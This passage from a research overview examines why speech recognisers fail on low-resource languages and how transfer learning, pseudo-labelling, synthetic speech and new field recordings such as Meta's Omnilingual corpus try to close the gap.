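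*WaxalNet*, which used the same collection, reports a WER of 29.6% in Amharic and 18.8% in Malagasy for a much smaller version of Whisper. Neither scarcity nor Whisper's treatment of Amharic letters can therefore be the main explanation. The difference probably comes from how the two teams trained their models.

Decoders that write from left to right are generally prone to repetition loops. A CTC model outputs at most one unit for each stretch of sound, which limits the length of its output. *WaxalNet* found loops in 1.2% of clips for the smallest Whisper model and in almost none for CTC models. In one clip of Soga, a Ugandan language, Whisper transcribed the opening correctly and then repeated "emiti" more than 100 times.

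Loops also occur in languages with plenty of data. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) blanked out 30% of the audio in a set of recordings. A small Whisper model then added 51,797 words that nobody had said, and 86% of them were repetitions. For a model without a text-writing decoder, repetitions made up under 2% of the added words. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) traces the loops to a few parts of Whisper's decoder, using English and Japanese clips that tend to trigger them. Intervening on one of these parts suppressed repetition by 78%. The triggers include noisy audio, unclear audio and switches between languages. Speech in a low-resource language probably affects a model with little training in that language much as unclear audio does.

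### Tone and long words

For a tonal language, a model has to learn from transcribed speech which pitch patterns go with which words or accent marks. Because one person's high tone may be lower than another's low tone, it needs recordings of many speakers as well as many hours of speech. The evidence is mixed on whether tone is the cause where error rates stay high, though it is an obvious candidate.

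In *How Architecture, Typology, and Adaptation Strategies Shape ASR for Low-Resource African Languages*, Muchai, Chege and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on the same amount of data, 200 hours, for each of six East African languages. Maasai and Kalenjin had the highest character error rates with all three models, and Swahili and Kikuyu generally had the lowest. The team points to the structure of Maasai and Kalenjin, which have tone, long words with many parts, and rules that make the vowels within a word match.

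The languages had equal hours of fine-tuning data, so the amount of that data can't explain the gap. Linguistic structure may not explain all of it either, because Kikuyu is also tonal, and so is Dholuo, which did nearly as well. Maasai and Kalenjin were also the only two of the six languages that one of the models, MMS, did not already support.

*WaxalNet* tested whether languages that use more accents and special letters have more errors, and found no such pattern across 17 languages written in the Latin alphabet. Ikposo, spoken in Togo and Ghana, stood out with a WER of 69.2% after fine-tuning, despite having about 104 hours in the collection. Luganda reached 11.2% with 46 hours. Ikposo spells some vowels with special letters. Merging these with ordinary letters before scoring lowered its WER by 10 to 13 points, to near 60%, and nobody has explained the remaining errors.

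Languages such as Shona, in Zimbabwe, combine the subject, tense and object in a single long word. Many of these words will appear once or never in a small collection of transcribed speech, so the model has to spell them from the sound alone, which leads to errors. Long words also raise the word error rate however much data there is, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. After Diack and colleagues fine-tuned MMS on Shona, 5.1% of characters and 30.5% of words were wrong.

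Amharic shows the opposite effect. Each of its letters stands for a consonant and a vowel together, so its words are short on the page. According to *WaxalNet*'s figures, at the same word error rate, the character error rate in Amharic is more than twice that in Shona. Transcripts in two languages with equal word error rates may therefore differ a lot in readability.

### Two languages in one sentence

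Whisper transcribes mixed-language sentences badly, partly because its decoder is designed to start each clip with a marker that names one language, and the output follows that marker. In a mixed sentence, any single marker is wrong for part of the clip. This may be why Whisper got nearly every Yoruba word wrong in mixed Yoruba and English speech.

Some languages have no language marker in Whisper. The *WaxalNet* team fine-tuned a small Whisper model on about 5,400 clips of Luganda without a marker, and it produced long passages of English for 124 of 638 test clips. Training it for fewer steps raised that number to 192. The team attributes the errors to the model's language identification, which defaulted to English. Another copy, trained without a marker on 18 other languages together, did not have the problem.

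More transcripts help with mixed-language speech only if they include it, and transcribers must agree on how to write it. A French word in a sentence from a Malian or Beninese language can keep its French spelling or take a local one. Banga and colleagues' later rounds of checking targeted, among other things, the points where speakers change language. Without agreed spellings, a recogniser can write an understandable version of a borrowed word and the word error rate (WER) will still count it as wrong.

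### From reading aloud to conversation

People reading aloud speak in complete sentences, at an even pace, and use the vocabulary of written text. In conversation they hesitate, start again, drop syllables and use words that don't appear in the texts recorded for training. A model trained on read speech has few examples of these features, however many hours of recordings it learns from.

IndicWhisper, a speech recogniser for Indian languages, was trained on about 10,700 hours of public recordings, largely read speech. Banga and colleagues compared it with the same version of Whisper fine-tuned on around 3,500 hours of phone conversations per language from their own dataset. On test sets from IndicWhisper's training sources, the two models performed about equally in most of the six languages. On conversational speech that neither had trained on, IndicWhisper's error rate was above 32% in every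 language and the other model's was below 17%, using a lenient word error rate that ignores differences in spelling or form that don't change the content. The near tie on the first tests suggests that the gap comes mainly from the kind of speech in the training data.

The topic of the training speech also affects errors. Muchai and colleagues added 38 hours of Kikuyu speech about farming to 200 hours of general Kikuyu. They estimated that 38 more hours of general speech would have lowered the character error rate (CER) by less than one percentage point. The farming speech lowered one model's CER by up to 83% on recordings from the same collection. On farming speech from a different source, Whisper's CER fell by up to 70%, but that of MMS rose from 32% to 56%. They had trained only a small add-on layer for MMS, which seems to have learned features specific to the first collection.

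A good test score can mislead when the training and test recordings come from the same collection of read speech, as they did in a study of Fongbe, a tonal language with about 2.2 million speakers, mostly in Benin. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12.3-hour corpus compiled from two public sources, with only 5.7 hours used for training and the rest for monitoring and testing the model. A fine-tuned version of MMS reached a WER of 9.48% with tone marks included, compared with 23.7% for MMS before fine-tuning and 44.04% for a 2016 system on the same test.

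The team then ran the model on about 25 hours of Fongbe from YouTube and asked native speakers to rate 50 random clips from 0 to 100. The average rating was 36.5, and only 20% of the clips scored 60 or more. The model confused tone marks, had trouble with names and made errors where speakers switched to French. Hausa has many speakers and a better-resourced model from a Nigerian government centre, which scored 57.4 on Hausa YouTube clips.

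Fifty clips per language is a small sample, and the Fongbe videos included a good deal of music, so the drop does not cleanly measure the difference between read and conversational speech. Adjovi and colleagues conclude that about 12 hours are enough for a competitive recogniser. By their own results, this is true for the read-speech test but not for the speech that people in Benin put online.

The Fongbe model's confidence scores also did not reveal its errors. Its average confidence in its YouTube transcripts was 0.84 out of 1, compared with 0.73 for the Hausa model, whose transcripts the native speakers rated much higher. Filtering the Fongbe transcripts by these scores would have kept most of the bad ones.

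## Why do most languages have so little transcribed speech?

Adjovi and colleagues had only about 12 hours of Fongbe, while a recogniser for English can learn from hundreds of thousands of hours. Engineers paid for very few of those English hours, because most transcribed speech in the major languages is a by-product of other work. A broadcaster subtitles a programme for deaf viewers, a parliament publishes a record of its debates, or a volunteer reads aloud a novel whose text is already online. Each produces a recording with roughly matching text, which engineers only have to align and cut into short clips.

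LibriSpeech, a standard English collection, comes from audiobooks. Keren and colleagues' other sources for Omnilingual ASR include speech from the European Parliament (VoxPopuli), the Croatian parliament (ParlaSpeech-HR) and the Norwegian parliament (NPSC). Broadcast archives are another source. For Arabic, *Advancing Arabic Speech Recognition Through Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) cites MGB-2, a collection of broadcast speech in several dialects. Croatian and Norwegian have very roughly five million speakers each, far fewer than Fulani, but each has a state that pays people to transcribe parliamentary speeches.

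### What went into Whisper

By 2022 the web held far more of this material than any research collection. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, trained the original Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio that already had transcripts. A year earlier, other researchers had merged seven existing collections and reached 5,140 hours. Mintlify's *model card*, a copy of OpenAI's documentation, gives the mix:

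| Language of the speech | Language of the transcript | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 438,000 | 65% |
| Other languages | English | 126,000 | 18% |
| Other languages | The same language | 117,000 | 17% |

Nearly 100 languages share the last row, and most of them had less than 1,000 hours. Radford and colleagues attribute this to their collection method, which drew mainly on English-centric parts of the internet. The mix of languages therefore reflects where they collected data as well as how much was available.

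More than half of the non-English speech in Whisper's training data came with English text. A program identified the languages of the speech and the transcript, and the developers used a pair to train speech recognition only if the two matched. They used mismatched pairs with English transcripts to train translation and discarded the rest, so a Lingala interview with French subtitles would have been excluded. In countries where people speak one language and write another, this rule probably removed much of the little transcribed speech that existed.

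The filter also mistook some English speech for Welsh. Welsh appeared to have 9,000 hours of speech with English translations, more than French, Spanish or Russian, but the team found that most of it was English speech with English captions.

Whisper generally made fewer errors in languages for which it had more training speech. Across the languages in the FLEURS test, the amount of training speech accounted for 83% of the variation in word error rate, with both measured on a logarithmic scale.

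OpenAI expanded Whisper's training data for large-v3 in a way that probably favours languages that were already ahead. According to its model card, *Whisper*, large-v3 was trained on one million hours of web audio with existing transcripts and four million hours transcribed by its predecessor, large-v2. On FLEURS, large-v2 had a WER of 3.0% in Spanish and 94.8% in Yoruba. Its Spanish transcripts would therefore be good training material, while its Yoruba ones would be nearly worthless, so a language needs a decent recogniser before it can benefit from this method.

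### Where nobody writes the subtitles

Minority languages in Bangladesh lack the audiobooks, subtitles and parliamentary transcripts that provide transcribed speech in larger languages. About 98% of the country's 170 million people speak Bengali as their first language. *Oral to Web* (Rashid, 2026) describes its around 40 minority languages as mostly oral, with little or no written tradition or presence online. Many have no standard spelling. Without one, there are few books to record as audiobooks and no newspapers, and a broadcaster that wanted to subtitle a programme would first have to decide how to write the language. There are no parliamentary transcripts in these languages because Parliament does its business in Bengali.

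For these languages, transcribed speech has to be created from scratch through fieldwork. Rashid's project recorded 77 speakers in nine districts and produced about 107 hours across 42 language varieties, an average of roughly two and a half hours each. Its transcripts are in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which linguists use to write down sounds. Keren and colleagues do not count phonetic transcription as an established writing system, so these hours would not have qualified a language for Omnilingual ASR.

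Scripture is the main exception to this shortage. Missionary organisations have translated the Bible into many languages that have few other books, sometimes devising the spelling themselves, and have recorded readings for people who do not read. The reader follows a fixed text divided into numbered verses, so the sound is easy to match to the words. Many of the recordings are freely available online. The CMU Wilderness collection of Bible recordings covers nearly 700 languages, and the readings used to train Meta's MMS models cover more.

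No other kind of recording covers nearly as many languages as recordings of the Bible. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2021) compared six language technologies by the number of languages with published results. Speech synthesis, which turns text into speech, had the most, with more than 630 languages, all from a single study that used the Bible recordings. Question answering had results for 17 languages.

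The languages that have any transcribed speech at all are therefore to some extent the ones that missionaries chose.

### Money and citations

Some transcripts are cheap because they are by-products of other work, but researchers and companies could still choose to pay for the rest. To study these choices, Blasi and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of more than 60,000 papers on language technology, for mentions of each language. They then asked whether the number of papers on a language follows its number of speakers or the size of its speakers' economy.

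They estimated a language's economy by giving its speakers a proportional share of their country's GDP. Nahuatl's 1.7 million speakers are about 1.3% of Mexico's population, so Nahuatl gets 1.3% of Mexico's GDP. For a language spoken in one country, this amounts to:

GDP of a language = number of speakers × national GDP per person

The estimate is based partly on the number of speakers, so the two measures rise and fall together. It also uses the country's average income, which presumably overstates the income of Nahuatl speakers in Mexico.

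GDP predicted the number of papers about a language better than speaker numbers did. The team scored each model on how well it predicted paper counts for languages left out of the fitting. With the GDP model's score set at 0, the model using speaker numbers scored −70 and a model using neither scored −437. The gap of 70 is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Population still matters, because speaker numbers alone gave most of the GDP model's improvement over the model using neither. When two languages have the same number of speakers, researchers write more about the one in the richer country.

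Blasi and colleagues also checked whether papers that cover more languages are cited more. They ranked each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same year and venue, and found that the number of languages did not help predict the rank. A researcher who does the extra work of testing ten languages can expect about as many citations as one who tests only English.

Comparing citations by the number of languages a paper covers does not show whether work on small languages earns fewer citations, because a paper on Bambara alone and a paper on English alone both count as covering one language. Keren and colleagues argue that work on small languages is harder to publish, because progress in a small language rarely improves scores on the benchmarks that researchers follow. Their explanation is plausible, and they know the field well, but they did not measure this effect.

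Academic rewards have encouraged people to contribute data when each language needs only a small dataset. Blasi and colleagues give the example of UniMorph, a project on generating the correct form of a word, such as "runs" from "run". Specialists contributed small, carefully checked sets of examples, often in return for co-authorship, and the task now has results in more than 140 languages. Speech recognition needs many more hours of work per language, as well as computing power, and co-authorship doesn't fund either.

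### Models and datasets on Hugging Face

Published papers leave out much of what companies and hobbyists build. *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the models and datasets for 6,003 languages on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, between 2020 and 2025.

The study found that models and datasets were extremely concentrated in a few languages. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (every language has the same number) to 1 (one language has them all), was 0.910. Many models list dozens or hundreds of languages, which makes the spread look more even than it is. Counting only models and datasets made for a single language raised the coefficient to 0.966. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia, gained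 about four a year on average.

Among the 1,732 languages with at least one model, speaker numbers explained only 30% of the variation in the number of models (R² = 0.304). By the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Breton, with around 200,000 speakers in France, has as many models as Igbo, with about 31 million, mostly in Nigeria. Nigerian Pidgin has about 85 million speakers and ten models.

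Most of the languages with far more models than their populations would predict are European, including Finnish and three Saami languages of the far north. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to the European Union's support for minority languages, but they did not test that explanation. Policies to protect living speakers do not explain why Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English also have unusually many models. Scholars care about these languages, and their texts are clean and out of copyright.

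These figures measure effort, not accuracy. They also combine speech with text, so a language could have a high count on Hugging Face and still have almost no transcribed speech. The same caution applies to Blasi and colleagues, whose papers cover every kind of language technology. The evidence for speech alone is more limited but shows the same pattern, as with Marathi and Welsh in Omnilingual's training data.

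### Market, state, writing or research rewards

Four explanations are in play, and the evidence is better at ruling things out than at choosing between them.

Both studies, using different data, found that speaker numbers alone do not explain the gap. Market size could still explain it if measured by spending power, because Blasi and colleagues found that national income adds explanatory power beyond the number of speakers. This would also explain why minority languages in rich countries are poorly covered, because their small communities make small markets. Occhini and colleagues found at least one model for 14.7% of the languages of Nigeria, 14% of those of the United States and 6.8% of those of Australia, so national wealth alone evidently does not ensure coverage of a country's smaller languages.

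A written tradition has the most direct link to transcribed speech, since nobody can transcribe a language consistently without an agreed spelling. Occhini and colleagues also ran a regression to find which features of a language predict its number of models. The strongest predictor was having a Bible translation, ahead of speaker numbers and the amount of data in two large collections. A Bible translation is a sign of an agreed spelling, a body of text to train on and a history of outside interest, so the result supports the importance of writing but does not show which of these matters. Writing is also not enough, since Igbo has a standard spelling and a Bible but only ties with Breton.

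State policy is harder to assess. When Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models, the count fell gradually until about the 116th language and much more steeply after that. Nearly all the languages before the steep drop are official languages of states or international bodies, used by the schools, administrations and publishers that produce subtitles and parliamentary records. But official languages also tend to have richer speakers and longer written traditions, so the drop fits all three explanations. In the regression, a language's institutional status was not among the four features with a significant effect. Official support may matter little, or it may work by producing the text that the regression had already counted.

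The case of Darija, the Arabic that more than 90% of Moroccans speak, suggests that policy does matter, at least in the choice of which variety to write. Occhini and colleagues say that developers prefer standard varieties, in this case Modern Standard Arabic, because they expect them to be more widely useful. Another, simpler reason is probably the shortage of written Darija. Moroccan newspapers and official documents mostly use Modern Standard Arabic or French, so little existing text matches what Darija's tens of millions of speakers say.

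Research incentives explain the least about differences between languages. A lack of extra citations for covering more languages would help explain why researchers default to English, but not why Breton has as many models as a language with 150 times as many speakers.

The effects of the market and the state are the hardest to separate with this evidence. Both studies compare different languages, and those with paying customers usually also have parliaments and public broadcasters. A better test would follow individual languages before and after they gained official status or a television channel, but neither study does this.

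## Can models trained on many languages make up for missing transcripts?

Few under-served languages will soon gain a parliament or broadcaster that transcribes speech as part of its work. The main alternative is transfer, in which developers train one model on many languages so that what it learns from the well-recorded ones reduces the amount of transcribed speech a new language needs.

Transfer from pre-training helps a great deal. Zolkepli fine-tuned several recognisers on 50 low-resource languages, with an average of 98 minutes of speech each, then trained the same networks from random weights. The randomly initialised versions ended 60 to 77 points of CER behind. Their training settings were less carefully chosen, but that could explain only a small part of the gap. Twelve of the languages, including Ladino, Swiss German and Lule Sami, are not on any of the models' lists of supported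 languages. On those 12, every model had a CER of at least 46% before fine-tuning, and the best model reached 11.7% afterwards.

### How the languages share one model

Omnilingual ASR is the largest published example of the method. Keren and colleagues pre-trained a model to fill in hidden stretches of sound, using 3.84 million hours of speech in 1,239 identified languages and another 460,000 hours in unidentified languages. Many languages use similar vowels, consonants and pitch movements, so training on one helps with others. To keep the languages with the most audio from dominating, they sampled recordings in proportion to the square root of each language's share of the audio, so a language with 100 times as much audio as another came up only ten times as often.

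The team then built one alphabet for all the languages from the 9,812 characters left in the transcripts after removing punctuation, emojis and characters that occurred fewer than five times. Swahili and Luganda both use the letter "m", for example, so Swahili transcripts also help the model learn when to write "m" in Luganda. But with a shared alphabet, the model can also pick the wrong script. The CTC versions sometimes wrote a whole clip in another language's letters.

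In the last step, multilingual fine-tuning, the team attached a decoder to the pre-trained encoder and trained both on transcribed speech in all the languages together. One version has a simple CTC decoder. The other has a 1.2-billion-parameter decoder, built like a large language model, that generates text from left to right. Users can specify the language and script for this second version, but it also works without that label because the team supplied it for only half of the training examples. On Common Voice, giving the label reduced CER from 11.8% to 7.9%.

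Small languages also needed extra weight during fine-tuning. In trials with a smaller model, languages with under ten hours of transcribed speech had a CER of 26.4% when the team sampled each language and collection in proportion to its number of recordings, and 21.1% when it sampled them all equally. But equal sampling gave so much weight to scripture readings that accuracy fell on noisier collections, so the team settled on a compromise between the two.

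### USM, MMS and Omnilingual ASR

Google's Universal Speech Model (USM), from 2023, used this recipe with 12 million hours of YouTube audio, but Google did not release the model. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), from the same year, had far less audio and many more languages, thanks mostly to religious recordings. It also gave each language its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software swaps in when someone uses that language. Omnilingual ASR followed in November 2025, with more languages than MMS, nearly nine times as much audio and a larger encoder. The comparison below comes from Keren and colleagues:

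| Model | Audio for pre-training | Languages with transcripts | Encoder parameters | Best CER on FLEURS (102 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USM | 12 million hours | About 100 | 2 billion | 6.5% |
| MMS | About 500,000 hours | About 1,100 | 1 billion | 6.3% |
| Omnilingual ASR | 4.3 million hours | More than 1,600 | Up to 7 billion | 6.1% |

The scores are nearly the same, although USM had 24 times as much audio as MMS. FLEURS may be too easy a test to separate them, especially because Meta had trained its models on other recordings from it.

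The benefit of more pre-training is easier to see on Meta's new collection of unscripted speech. An encoder with about 300 million parameters, pre-trained on 436,000 hours of audio in 128 languages, reached a CER of 30.3% after fine-tuning. An encoder of the same size pre-trained on ten times as much audio, in far more languages, reached 26.4%, and the 7-billion-parameter encoder reached 20.8%. Together, the extra audio and the larger model removed a little under a third of the errors.

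Transcripts made a bigger difference. Keren and colleagues trained a full-sized model without their newly recorded collections and tested it on the languages found only in those collections. Its CER was 47.0%. Adding the new recordings, roughly ten hours per language, to the training data lowered the CER to 22.6%.

### Ten recordings from the user

Most languages don't have even ten hours of transcribed speech, so the team built another version that can attempt a new language from a handful of transcribed recordings. In each training exercise, the model received several recordings with their transcripts, then had to transcribe one more recording in the same language. After enough of these exercises in enough languages, it learned to use the transcribed recordings as a guide. Someone whose language is missing can supply a few transcribed recordings, which the software passes to the model along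 with each new clip. The model's weights don't change, so the user doesn't have to train anything.

To test this, the team kept the transcripts of 32 languages out of the training data:

| Decoder | Transcribed examples supplied | CER on the 32 languages |
|---|---|---|
| CTC | None | 26.3% |
| Language-model style | None | 31.0% |
| Language-model style | 5 | 17.6% |
| Language-model style | 10 | 14.4% |

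Much of the gain seems to be in spelling. Without examples, the model trained without German transcripts wrote "vas komt als nekstes". With examples, it wrote "was komt als nächstes", which is missing only one letter. Another version, trained without English transcripts and given five examples, wrote that a school "encuriges it stoedents to partisipate in ekstra curricular activities". An English speaker can work out the meaning, but the text would make a poor caption.

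A CER of 14.4% probably means about four words in ten are wrong. In Zolkepli's comparison, two fine-tuned versions of Whisper had CERs of 14.2% and 14.3%, and both had a WER of about 43%.

The system would probably do worse on a language that is new to every part of it. Half of the 32 languages were well-resourced, and German, for example, has close relatives in the training data. Without examples, the same type of model had a CER of 31.0% on the well-resourced languages and 47.0% on the newly recorded ones, though the new recordings are also harder because they are unscripted. The examples came from the same collection as the clip to be transcribed, so they shared its recording style. The encoder had also probably processed untranscribed audio in many of the 32 languages.

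Choosing examples similar in meaning to the new clip also cut the error rate by up to 11% compared with random ones. Keren and colleagues then supplied the test clip itself, with its correct transcript, as all five examples. The model still got 10% to 16% of the characters wrong, depending on the collection, so it uses the examples but can't reliably copy an answer even when they contain it.

*WaxalNet* includes a harder test, on unscripted speech in seven African languages. Given ten examples, Omnilingual's 7-billion-parameter model had a WER of 26.9% in Malagasy and 72.4% in Wolaytta, an Ethiopian language. Models less than a quarter of its size, fine-tuned on each language's own recordings, had WERs 19.4 points lower on average, even though Omnilingual's original training had already included all seven languages.

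### Fine-tuning on the language itself

The *WaxalNet* team had between 25 and 190 hours of training speech for each of its 19 languages. This table gives WERs for the largest Omnilingual model as downloaded and for two smaller models after fine-tuning on each language:

| Language | Omnilingual 7B, untouched | MMS 300M, fine-tuned | Omnilingual 300M with language-model decoder, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
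| Wolaytta | 85.2% | 38.2% | 36.6% |
| Sidama | 72.7% | 35.5% | 28.2% |
| Tigrinya | 61.3% | 44.7% | 37.0% |
| Luganda | 31.9% | 16.7% | 11.2% |
| Shona | 25.4% | 23.4% | 21.3% |
| Lingala | 35.3% | 36.1% | 30.1% |
| Average of 19 | 52.3% | 36.2% | 31.5% |

The gain is nearly 50 points in Wolaytta but almost nothing in Lingala, where a larger MMS model with its ready-made Lingala adapter reached 29.5% without further training. Lingala was probably better represented in the original data.

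Fine-tuning also made the Omnilingual model less accurate on read speech in six of the languages, raising its WER from 36.7% to 42.0%. On a single processor thread, the fine-tuned model takes four to five times as long as the recording lasts, and it needs 10.5 GB of memory, which rules out most cheap phones. The CTC version runs about four times faster than real time in 3.2 GB, but its average WER is 3.5 points higher.

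Fine-tuning on recordings in other languages did not make up for missing transcripts. The team fine-tuned Omnilingual on 18 of the languages and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this with seven different languages held out. Each time, the WER was 6 to 47 points higher than before the fine-tuning, presumably because the model had lost some of what it learned earlier.

Fine-tuning on many languages together also doesn't seem to help much. One model for all 19 languages was a point worse on average than 19 separate ones, though it takes far less storage and is much easier to maintain. Zolkepli found that a small recogniser had a CER 2.8 points lower when trained on each language alone, and that training on 40 languages first gave no lasting advantage in learning another ten. In an October 2026 study of six East African languages, Muchai and colleagues compared the two approaches 12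 times, and training on a single language did better in ten. Pre-training has probably already provided most of the benefit of combining these languages.

Training on a closely related language can still help a little. MMS had no adapter for Maasai or Kalenjin, so Muchai and colleagues started from the adapters for Samburu, which Maasai speakers can understand, and Sabaot, a variety of Kalenjin. The character error rate was 6% to 20% lower than with a new adapter trained on the same recordings.

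The same study compared three models after fine-tuning them on 200 hours of speech in each language. Microsoft's Phi-4, a general language model that also accepts audio, officially recognises speech in only eight languages, yet it had the lowest CER in four of the six tested. MMS, which covers more than 1,100 languages, came close behind. Most of the team works for Microsoft, so the ranking deserves some caution, but it suggests that the number of languages a model covers is a poor guide to which model will adapt best.

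The Whisper result is harder to interpret. Whisper's CER in Kikuyu was 71%, against 21% for Phi-4. But Akera and colleagues' larger version of Whisper did far better in Kikuyu, even though they measured word errors, which usually gives a higher rate than measuring character errors. Muchai and colleagues left repetition loops in the output, which may explain much of the difference.

The models also differed in how much they gained from more recordings. With 450 hours per language instead of 150, the CER of MMS fell by only 0.7 points, probably because the team trained just its small adapters. Phi-4's CER fell by 4.4 points on average and by 10 points in Maasai, but rose by 5 points in Swahili.

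Results from very small collections need careful reading. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (Duart, Fonseca and Chacón, 2026) reports a character error rate of 7.45% and a word error rate of 37.5% using about half an hour of speech in Baniwa, an Amazonian language. The clips average 1.4 seconds and are mostly single words and short phrases from a dictionary project. The scores come from roughly 70 clips that the team also used to decide when to stop training. The model might help with more dictionary entries, but these results don't show how it would handle conversation.

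### Transcripts made by machines

Recordings without transcripts are much easier to find than recordings with them, so developers also let a recogniser write the missing text. *Align-Consistency* (2026) describes the usual procedure, known as self-training or pseudo-labelling. A seed model, trained on whatever human transcripts exist, transcribes new recordings, and its output becomes training data. In some versions, the model transcribes each small batch with its latest weights and learns from the result at once. The training program tries to minimise:

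total error = average error on human transcripts + γ × average error on machine transcripts

The number γ sets how much the machine transcripts count.

Whisper large-v3, which was trained mostly on transcripts generated by large-v2, is the best-known product of this approach. Before fine-tuning, large-v3 had a CER of 50.3% on Zolkepli's 50 languages, against 57.8% for large-v2. Some of that gain may come from the extra web transcripts that OpenAI added at the same time. After fine-tuning, the two models' CERs were less than a percentage point apart.

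Training can reinforce the seed model's errors because the training program treats machine transcripts as correct. If the seed model writes the German "was" as "vas", it will do so in every new transcript, and training on those transcripts will reinforce the spelling. Random errors partly cancel out over many clips, but consistent ones don't. This is a serious problem for low-resource languages, where the seed model is weak and its errors are often consistent.

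One remedy is to throw out the bad transcripts, if they can be identified. In *Pretrained ASR Pseudo-labeling for Noisy Police Audio*, Chaparala, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the model's own confidence scores failed to separate good transcripts from bad on police radio from Baltimore and Chicago. Asking a large language model to reject transcripts that made no sense in context worked better, though still far from perfectly. Training one recogniser on another's transcripts also looked promising, perhaps because the two make different mistakes.

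Those recordings are in English, which language models handle very well. Adjovi and colleagues found that in Fongbe the recogniser's confidence was high even when its transcripts were poor. A language model trained on little Fongbe text would probably be poor at judging what makes sense.

### Synthetic speech

Another approach does the reverse, generating synthetic speech from text. Ibaraki and Chiang (2026), in *Error Rate is Not Enough*, tested it on four languages with 48 to 286 minutes of transcribed speech. They randomly replaced some words in the existing transcripts with others from the same collection, then generated audio of the new sentences with a speech synthesiser. No synthesiser existed for these languages, so they used a general one with five fixed voices.

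They also tried masking, a standard technique that hides random parts of the real recordings during training so that the model can't depend on any single cue. The WERs were:

| Language | Minutes of speech | Real speech only | With synthetic speech | With masking | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nashta (Balkans) | 48 | 59.1% | 57.6% | 56.0% | 51.1% |
| Shinekhen Buryat (Inner Mongolia) | 97 | 45.3% | 45.2% | 44.4% | 42.9% |
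| Kakabe (Guinea) | 99 | 47.8% | 46.5% | 45.7% | 43.1% |
| Vatlongos (Vanuatu) | 286 | 36.8% | 36.0% | 34.7% | 31.6% |

Synthetic speech alone gave gains small enough to be due to chance. Combined with masking, it lowered WER by 2.4 to 8.0 points, more than the sum of the two separate gains. The benefit came from the new sentences in the altered transcripts, because synthetic readings of the original transcripts never did better. In a parallel test on English, the extra gain from combining the methods had disappeared by 100 hours of real speech.

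Models trained with the synthetic recordings also inserted 18% more consonants that nobody had said. Ibaraki and Chiang suggest that this is because synthetic audio has no breaths or background noise, so the model doesn't learn to ignore them. Masking removed this problem but slightly increased tone errors in Kakabe, which the synthetic sentences then reduced. Random replacement makes rare words more common in the training data, and in Kakabe the rare words carry a large share of the tone marks.

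The main attraction of synthetic speech is its price. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025) cites an estimate that high-quality synthetic voice data in Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa costs less than 1% as much as human recordings, but warns that models trained on synthetic data struggle with real speech. A good synthesiser also needs transcribed speech in the language, so the method is weakest for the languages with the fewest transcripts. Guzmán, Beyene and colleagues (2026), in *OpenBibleTTS*, built synthesisers for 37 under-represented languages from Bible recordings, and they note that recent improvements in synthetic voices have gone mostly to well-resourced languages.

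### The part of the shortage that remains

Training on other languages removes most of the need for large amounts of speech in the target language, because a network can learn from them what speech sounds like. People still have to transcribe the target language to supply its spelling, its vocabulary and examples of how people talk, as well as recordings to test whether the recogniser works.

One of Zolkepli's experiments helps to locate the boundary. Freezing the encoder of a small recogniser meant that fine-tuning could change only the part that writes text. Its average CER on the 50 languages still fell from 60.9% to 21.0%, close to the 18.2% it reached when every weight could change. The encoder, pre-trained mostly on other languages, already represented the new sounds well enough. (This depends on a capable decoder. A CTC model with a frozen encoder stayed at 77.6%.)

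As with Kinyarwanda, the first transcripts help the most. With 25 clips per language, or two to three minutes of speech, the same recogniser's CER fell to 39.3%. Collecting more clips helps more than training repeatedly on the same ones. Three passes over 1,000 clips per language gave a CER 9.7 points lower than 24 passes over 100 clips per language.

Limited vocabulary is also a problem. Zolkepli built a simple model of word sequences from each language's transcripts and added it to MMS, and WER fell from 40.1% to 34.4%. In the typical language, about a fifth of the words in the test recordings did not appear in those transcripts, and only more text or transcribed speech in that language can supply the missing words.

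## What does it take to record and transcribe a new language?

Someone has to find people who speak the language, record them and type out what they said. Meta paid for this work in 348 languages to build the Omnilingual ASR Corpus, its collection of unscripted speech. Keren and colleagues describe the process in detail, from the first question to the finished transcript.

### Ten speakers, an hour each

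Meta planned to collect ten hours of speech per language, with ten native speakers talking for an hour each. Local organisations recruited and paid the speakers, often in remote areas. Each language also needed an established writing system.

The speakers answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances. Meta supplied more than 1,500 questions, far more than anyone could answer in an hour, so people could skip those they found dull or uncomfortable. Many strayed from the question, which suited the team. One speaker began by imagining life as a bird and ended by describing how the local birds build their nests. The questions came in English and six other major languages, but speakers had to answer in their own language.

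Typists had to write exactly what they heard, including grammatical mistakes and repeated words. They spelled out numbers, marked broken-off words with a hyphen and used tags for laughter, noise, hesitation and anything unintelligible. Hesitation needed a tag because few languages have a standard spelling for sounds like "um".

Many speakers could not type up their own recordings. Some had no device that supported their script, and others spoke the language fluently but were less comfortable writing it. In some places a typist worked on site, while in others someone took notes by hand and another person typed them up later. Keren and colleagues found that each step between the speaker and the typed text made accuracy harder to achieve.

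The checks came in two rounds. When the first files arrived, software looked for corrupted audio, odd lengths and heavy noise, and linguists inspected a few files in every language. They then told the suppliers what to fix. After the final delivery, trained technicians compared recordings with transcripts in 279 of the languages and classed each fault as minor or critical. These were the commonest critical faults:

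| Fault in the recording | Share of files | Fault in the transcript | Share of files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long pause or silence | 27.3% | Does not match the recording | 51.2% |
| Speech cut off | 15.6% | Incomplete or summarised | 22.0% |
| Other voices | 10.6% | Wrong writing system | 10.5% |
| Background noise | 9.4% | Wrong tags | 8.2% |
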